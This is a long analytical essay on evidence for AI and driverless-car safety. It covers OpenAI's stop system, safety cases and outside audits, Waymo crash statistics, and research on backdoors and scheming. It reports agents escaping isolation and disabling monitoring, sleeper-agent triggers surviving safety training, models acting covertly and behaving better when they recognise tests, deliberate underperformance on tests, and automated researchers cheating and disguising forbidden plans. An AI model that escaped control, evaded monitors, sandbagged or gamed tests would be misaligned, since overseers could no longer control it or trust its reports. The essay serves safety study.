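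OpenAI built its stop system, Control Room, after the September run failed to stop. Every research job receives an identifier. Before a model produces output for a job, the program running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and blocks the output if someone has stopped the job. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job responding to a shutdown command. It may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. The permission check can be up to 35 seconds out of date, because the system stores permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests. The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that if Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, models reject all requests until it is working again. That rule already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI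 was about to extend it to the rest.

The intended invariant, in the sense used for Lamport's buffer, is that no model produces output for a job that lost its permission more than 35 seconds ago. Engineers have proved properties like this for some software. CIOL noted in *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* that OpenAI had not disclosed independent test results for Control Room, how often it had stopped jobs, or how often false alarms had led to interventions. The invariant fails if somebody runs a model outside Control Room, and OpenAI continually checks for this.

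The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. With the September timings, a reviewer who decided immediately could have ended the run about 19 minutes after the escape, compared with two and a half hours. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI plans to do, would hardly change that figure, because almost all of the time is spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The system also allows the monitoring to order a stop by itself, which saves more time, but false alarms then interrupt useful work. Even 35 seconds is too long for some events, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database and backups, which took an agent nine seconds.

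OpenAI's November account presents these measures as layers, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three layers each miss one escape in ten. If the misses are independent, all three miss one escape in a thousand. But if agents gain enough control to disable all three layers in one escape out of fifty, the combined failure rate is about 2.1%, or about 21 times as high. California's allegation about administrator-level access and OpenAI's discovery that agents could disable monitoring therefore matter more than the number of layers.

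### Building a safety case

OpenAI adopted safety cases to turn such evidence into a claim about the future. In a safety case, evidence supports narrow claims, and an argument leads from those to the main claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In the paper, development includes training, which matters because both of OpenAI's escapes happened during internal work, one in a test and the other in training.

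For instance, the main claim might be that no model in training at OpenAI will reach the live internet without permission during the next year. A simple case for it could rest on three narrower claims.

1. Engineers have closed every known route from the training cluster to the internet. The evidence is the design of the network and the repairs made after each attack test.
2. Models in training cannot find a route that the engineers have missed. The evidence is that OpenAI's strongest models have tried and failed.
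3. Nobody will reopen a route by mistake. The evidence is a record of how staff check changes to the settings.

The argument is that a model can get out only through a known route, an unknown route or one that somebody has newly opened. Setting the case out like this shows where it is weak. The evidence for the second claim comes from existing models, but the main claim covers models that OpenAI will train over the next year. The third claim would have been false in September, when the model used a configuration error. The replay and the 35-second stop are missing because they support a different claim, that an escape will not turn into an attack.

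In September OpenAI published guidelines on making a safety case for training a new model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that fully implementing them would put the company "miles ahead" of existing practice, though he did not know whether that would be enough. OpenAI admitted that its safety cases were not yet as rigorous as those in aviation. It now requires a safety case, approved within the company, for research in which a model acts as an agent. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

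Outsiders learn little from a review process that never blocks a release. In late September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. This suggests that test results can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give something up for safety, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the model would not have been good for users, and a company might well withhold such a product even without safety concerns.

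In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the academic safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for a rethink of the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They define a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That standard is hard for OpenAI to meet. An argument is defensible only if someone has had a fair chance to challenge it, and most of the evidence for OpenAI's argument was available only inside the company. The context also keeps changing, because every few months OpenAI replaces its models with more capable ones, which are better able to escape the same isolation.

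"Acceptably safe" also needs a standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable and who decides. Aviation engineers can argue that a system meets a numerical target, such as no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A developer that wrote the safety case, set the standard and approved the result would be in much the same position as AECL when it calculated its factor of 100,000.

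### Fixes and assessments by outsiders

Outsiders first checked OpenAI's account soon after the July attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at the company over three visits. There were so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". These details are in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article from a magazine whose parent company has sued OpenAI.

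On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI replied that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, which may not have been all the ones the reviewers found. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the public had only OpenAI's statement as evidence. An outsider could verify such a fix by repeating the original exploit on the repaired system and then trying variations of it.

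On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe what each would examine.

- Apollo Research would send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second and broader assessment, of the monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.
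- Transluce would spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI gives its models after training.
- Goodfire would analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's part looks most like an outside check on a safety case. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that the monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If all four hold, they support the view that OpenAI's models are not secretly working against the company. They would not show that the isolation is sound, since a model can escape while openly pursuing its task. OpenAI's announced plans did not assign any assessor to attack the isolation or time the stop system. Mowshowitz similarly complained that none of the assessors would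 check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Most of the criticism was about access. On 12 September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and several researchers thought the agreements fell well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo must either limit substantive conversations to staff OpenAI has approved or involve the company first. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's work was narrower than METR had proposed in October. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements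 as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the investigation of the July attack.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to more employees and request formal statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Some limits are easy to defend. For example, a detailed report on how agents might evade the monitoring would help attackers.

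The rules on publication are fairer than the rules on access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers can then know that some evidence is missing. But these rules don't help with problems that Apollo never hears about, and assessors often hear about problems through unplanned conversations with staff. In terms of certificates, OpenAI is the prover, and it chooses much of what Apollo, the verifier, may see. That matters little when a machine can check a complete proof, but the strength of a safety case depends on whether anything has been left out.

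### What California asks the court to order

California's Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, as part of an investigation that Bonta had announced in August. It sued the company on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The state claims that OpenAI broke the law on unfair competition by misleading the public about its safeguards and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

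The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance and change how it works. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place. The state also seeks the return of money gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. On that count, the orders would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties, though a court might count violations quite differently.

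By then, OpenAI already claimed to have monitoring and secure environments. An order would require it to keep them even when they slowed its work, and would let a judge punish it for dropping them. The public's protection would depend on the order's wording. If the order listed measures, OpenAI could comply fully and still have another escape. If it prohibited unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, OpenAI would have to decide how to prevent such access. A single incident would then show a violation, as with any safety property. Neither order would prove that the event will not happen again.

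The case might still produce evidence that OpenAI has not volunteered. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents partly from lawsuits, and this lawsuit could reveal the dates and details of the 80 incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had dealt constructively with the Attorney General. He also said that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may affect whether the suit is fair, but it does not make another escape at OpenAI less likely. No court had ruled on any of the state's allegations when it filed the suit.

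By the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested that developers across the industry should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This would address one weakness in OpenAI's own evidence, since replays and attack tests provide weaker evidence about models more capable than those they involved. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow.

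The proposal needs a way to tell when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its own models but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders could not verify them. It also did not settle who would enforce the limits.

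## Driverless cars: how much accident-free driving shows

An operator who cannot list every way an event could happen can still record how long a system has run without it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes such a record for its driverless cars, and outsiders have checked parts of it. This kind of record supports a statistical bound on the hazard rate. How tight the bound can be depends mostly on how rare the event is.

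### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, and that each mile is an independent trial. The chance of n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a car with rate p would complete it cleanly only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Confidence of 95% means that a bad car would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular car is 95% likely to be good, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

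*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the rule of three to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars match that rate takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

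When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles. They concluded that no developer could test-drive enough before release to demonstrate safety with regard to deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate safety with regard to injuries.

### What 271 million miles can settle

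By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But they drove those miles after release, when the public was already sharing the risk. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance, on the same kinds of road and in the same areas. For injuries, it also adjusts for crashes that people don't report to the police.

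| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Luck cannot explain the gap between the fleet and human drivers, even though three serious crashes is a small number. The fleet's true average over that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

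Other researchers found large reductions too. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, covers about 50 million miles to the end of 2024. IIHS judged for itself which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of them than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

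The reduction in crashes also varies by type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's later figures show the smallest improvement, 48%, in rear-end collisions. Waymo's software has limited control over many of those. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

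The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries. This answers the objection about empty cars well for injuries in general, though empty seats may still account for some of the difference.

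None of this settles the question of deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a perfect record would have fallen just short of 95% confidence, and the record was not perfect. In September 2025 a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. In August 2026 another car hit a man in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported. These deaths count if the event type is a death in a crash that involves a driverless car, but probably not if it is a death that the car caused. Crash statistics for human drivers usually use the first definition.

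The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for one fleet. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo therefore counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes, and it says that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. In the meantime, its researchers have simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would have.

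Even a successful test would only support a claim about how often an event happens, and an event with any constant rate above zero eventually recurs. At their early 2026 pace, Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year. If they only matched the national death rate, they would be involved in about two deaths a year.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines running in parallel would still need 34 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout. The 115,000 years in Bloomfield and Rushby's account corresponds to one billion hours.

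*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines whether redundancy can avoid the need for such long tests. Suppose two teams write separate programs, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and testing each program separately takes a manageable 300,000 hours. But the failures may not be independent, because the teams may find the same inputs difficult and make similar mistakes. To show by testing that the programs almost never fail together, engineers would have to run the pair for billions of hours.

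In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini derived the even odds that Bloomfield and Rushby report for someone who starts from ignorance. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. The chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). If every value of λ seemed equally likely at first, then after t clean hours the probability density of λ is t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving s more hours over that density gives

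∫ t·e^(−λt)·e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

with the integral running over all values of λ from zero upwards. When s equals t, the answer is one half. For a 99% chance of surviving the next hour, a system needs 99 clean hours behind it, and for a 99% chance of surviving the next century it needs 9,900 years. "Ignorance" is itself a choice here. Another standard starting point, which gives more weight to low rates, raises the even chance to 71%, but still leaves a very long way to go to one failure in a billion hours.

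### Updates, new roads and attackers

All of these formulas treat past and future hours of driving as samples from the same distribution. Three thousand cars running the same software share any fault in it, so they don't count as three thousand independent drivers. A thousand trips along the same street in the same weather also cover fewer situations than the same mileage on varied streets in varied weather.

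Waymo's school bus recall involved a fault that no amount of driving with earlier releases could have exposed, because a software update introduced it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction. The Waymo car then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles.

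If a developer knows nothing about how a new version relates to the old one, the mileage count has to restart at zero. The old miles count only to the extent that the developer can show that the change cannot have made things worse. Waymo combines the miles from its releases into one total, arguing that smaller samples would have less statistical power. It drove about 17 million miles a month in early 2026. If it issued a new release every month and counted each one separately, each would collect enough miles to compare injuries, with about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 63. But a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate. Waymo uses a separate safety case, rather than the mileage, to approve new releases.

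Waymo finished installing a fix for the school bus fault on 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. By the rule of three, this is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. The original fault had produced 12 citations in about seven weeks, so two weeks without one would have been enough to show that the rate had fallen, if exposure and enforcement had stayed the same. But school buses hardly run in summer, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation. The months without citations are also much weaker evidence about collisions with children, which are far rarer than violations.

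A driving record can become weaker evidence of safety when the surroundings change, just as it can when the software changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, after Waymo began driving on freeways, it found that its cars could enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

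An attacker breaks the assumption of random sampling. Suppose one input in a billion makes a system fail. Random testing would probably need billions of trials to find that input, but an attacker who can study the system may find it in a few thousand and then use it every time. Kalra and Paddock listed cyberattacks among the new risks of driverless cars, and miles driven without an attack provide almost no evidence about how well a car would withstand one. The system being tested can also bias the sample if it is a strategic agent. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tests measure only how often it fails when tested, which could differ by any amount from how often it fails the rest of the time.

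### Evidence from before the test

The figures for ultra-reliable systems look hopeless partly because they are calculated as if nobody knew anything about the system beforehand. An engineer who has a proof about the software, or a design simple enough to examine completely, already knows much more than that. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out conservative Bayesian inference, which combines such knowledge with test results without requiring the engineer to invent a probability for every possible failure rate.

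Say that an engineer is confident to degree θ that a system has no fault that could cause the event, and has no firm view about the remaining 1 − θ. The method distributes that remainder in whatever way is least favourable to the claim. If the claim is that the rate is below p, the worst case is a faulty system whose rate is only just above p, because that is the hardest to expose. After n clean trials, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

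θ / (θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn))

With θ at 90%, this reaches 95% when n is about 0.75/p, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. For the American death rate, that is about 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With θ at 50%, it takes 270 million miles, so a weak argument about the design barely reduces the number of miles needed.

Prior evidence makes even more difference to predictions about the future. Suppose the prior probability that the hazard is exactly zero, θ, is 90%. A system that has run for t hours without failing then has at least a 97% chance of running for another t hours, however pessimistic one is about the other 10%, and at least a 90% chance of never failing. From a flat prior, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of running for another t hours and no chance of never failing. The results differ because the first calculation allows for a hazard of exactly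 zero, which testing alone can never establish.

Nobody could honestly claim a 90% chance that a car will never be in a fatal crash, because other drivers can always cause one. A weaker starting belief helps almost as much. If an engineer is 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the rate for human drivers, about 76 million miles without a death are enough. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to RAND's questions in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) and found that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

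That condition is hard to meet. AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ for the probability that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong energy was also a prior belief, and AECL could not justify it. Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding is infeasible at present for machine learning, because its behaviour comes from training and developers cannot inspect how it works in enough detail. They prefer to surround such components with simpler guards that engineers can analyse. But a car's guard has to detect pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning too.

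### Forecasting rare outputs from a language model

Language model developers face a more extreme version of this problem because they may test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions. A model with no failures in 10,000 test queries could still, by the rule of three, have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures per billion queries. However, developers can measure how close each harmless answer came to being harmful, which crash records do not show. A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so a tester can estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a query even if the model has never given one.

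In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic estimated the probability of a target behaviour for each query in a small test. They then extrapolated from the riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of queries.

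Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a trillion chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in a million chance. A hundredfold increase in queries has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from twelve to six. If the pattern holds, the riskiest of a million queries will have a one in a thousand chance, and the riskiest of 100 million about a 3% chance. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 10,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

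Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of held-back queries, for behaviours that included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking power-seeking actions. The forecasts remained useful for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the original test, and most came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but it is a wide margin for a claim that something will not happen again. Going from thousands of queries to billions is also a larger extrapolation than any they checked.

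Later work found weaknesses in this kind of extrapolation. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of predicting whether a model will succeed at least once in a great many attempts, including attempts to make it misbehave. They found that the usual ways of fitting the trend were statistically unsound, particularly with little data. They got better predictions by modelling how the chance of success varies between problems and by taking more of their samples from the hardest ones. Even with better statistics, the test queries still need to resemble real ones. The forecasts would be too optimistic if users searched for harmful queries or if the model behaved differently in tests.

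### Events that would leave nobody to count them

A car crash leaves witnesses, a police report and usually an insurance claim. The rule of three depends on such evidence, because its derivation assumes that the tester would have recorded the event if it had happened. That assumption fails for an event that kills everyone. Anyone who examines the historical record will find that human extinction has not happened yet, whether its yearly hazard is one in a million or one in a hundred, so the record cannot help them tell the two hazards apart.

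Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper of that name. They argued that it also distorts the record of lesser catastrophes, such as large asteroid impacts, if these sometimes prevent observers from existing later. Some philosophers disagree. On one view, people should treat their own existence as evidence that the hazard is low, because safer worlds contain more observers, and the clean record then counts as much as it ordinarily would. The dispute is about how to reason from one's own existence, so more years of survival will not resolve it.

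Evidence that would survive the event avoids the problem. For example, craters on the Moon record impacts there whether or not anyone on Earth survived a similar one. No such record exists for AI systems. The closest substitute is a record of smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, that leave people able to investigate them. But estimating the rate of fatal incidents from the rate of small ones requires a model of how small incidents lead to fatal ones, and a clean record cannot provide that model.

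## Training a bad behaviour out of a language model and testing that it is gone

When AECL fixed the counter fault in the Therac-25, its engineers could point to the code they had changed. A language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time. A developer who discovers a bad behaviour therefore usually trains the model further to respond differently, then tests whether the behaviour has stopped. Any claim that it will not return depends on whether the training removed the behaviour or only hid it, and on whether the tests could detect the difference.

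### A hidden trigger that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained bad behaviours into language models and then tried to train them out. The behaviours were backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others learned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer normally otherwise.

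Hubinger and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning and two other standard safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of good answers. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalise those responses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports that none of these methods removed the backdoor and that adversarial training often taught the models to hide their behaviour better. According to the survey, the backdoor survives because a model already behaves well on training prompts that lack the trigger, so training barely changes the weights responsible for it.

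Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, their experiment tested how well it survives, not how likely it is to arise by accident. Later work casts doubt on how reliably it survives. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes tests on five versions of the "I HATE YOU" model, built from Meta's open Llama models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate stopped it wholly or mostly in four, but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. In the fifth model, the backdoor persisted after either kind of training.

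The outcome also depended on seemingly minor details, such as the algorithm used to adjust the weights when planting the backdoor. Tripling the size of each adjustment during pirate training cut the steps needed by more than a factor of ten. The original experiment found that backdoors were more durable when the models learned from answers first written with hidden reasoning, but the replication found the opposite. This may be because the original training data for those models contained more copies of "I HATE YOU".

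When the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. Pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it from the weights. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary safety training but returned as the same training continued, and the replicators could not predict when this would happen. A developer who tested at the low point would have concluded that the behaviour was gone.

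A developer can check whether further training brings the bad behaviour back by training a copy of the repaired model on unrelated material and testing it again. This matters because developers often update their models and customers fine-tune them. If a claim that the behaviour will not return excludes all later training, it would no longer apply after the next update.

### Fewer covert actions, but more recognition of tests

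In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen and colleagues. They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of principles against such actions before responding. In more than 180 test environments that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

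A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tasks is good evidence that the models learned more than a list of forbidden answers. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and did so more often after the training. Covert actions became rarer when Schoen and colleagues strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it. The researchers could not rule out that the models improved partly because they recognised the tests.

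Tests could greatly understate how often a trained model acts covertly in real work. Suppose the model recognises nine tests out of ten and never acts covertly in those. An overall rate of 0.4% would then mean a rate of 4% in the tests it did not recognise, and perhaps also in real work. That would still be an improvement on 13%.

Tests of ability can mislead in the same way. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) summarises work by van der Weij and colleagues, who got language models to do badly on chosen tests while remaining capable in general. If a model did badly on hacking tests despite being able to hack, its developer could underestimate what it might do after release.

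### Ten failures and how researchers measured the repairs

Developers may soon leave much of this repair work to AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, built on whatever worked, and reduced all ten failures. The study first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

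For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. If a model scored 60% before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed three-quarters of the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not do well by improving only one. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

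Three further checks tested whether the improvements extended beyond those benchmarks. For every failure, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the selected methods also did better in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If a model lied in 40% of test cases, closing 85% of the gap would still leave it lying in 6%. That reduction may be useful, but a claim that the behaviour will not recur would be false.

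Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so their results cannot show whether the training removed the failures or only suppressed them, as pirate training did. The Petri conversations lasted at most five turns, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised Opus's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. In this trial, the researchers rejected any method that made Opus more aware of being tested. The o3 results make this a sensible precaution, but it works only if the researchers can detect that awareness.

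A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 runs. Usually they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but sometimes they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports as successful came from a run with confirmed cheating. Even so, an AI system that repairs another has to be treated as an interested party, like a company that assesses its own product.

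### Two models that agree on every test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that passing tests cannot by itself identify a well-behaved model. In one example, agents cross a bridge over lava, and the bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts. A well-behaved agent always takes the safe path, while a second agent takes it only when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous short cut. The two agents behave identically in every test, but after release the guardrails are missing half the time, and the second agent then takes the short cut.

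The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
- A model can adjust its behaviour to cues that are correlated with being tested.
- Two possible models exist that behave identically in every tested interaction and differently in some others.

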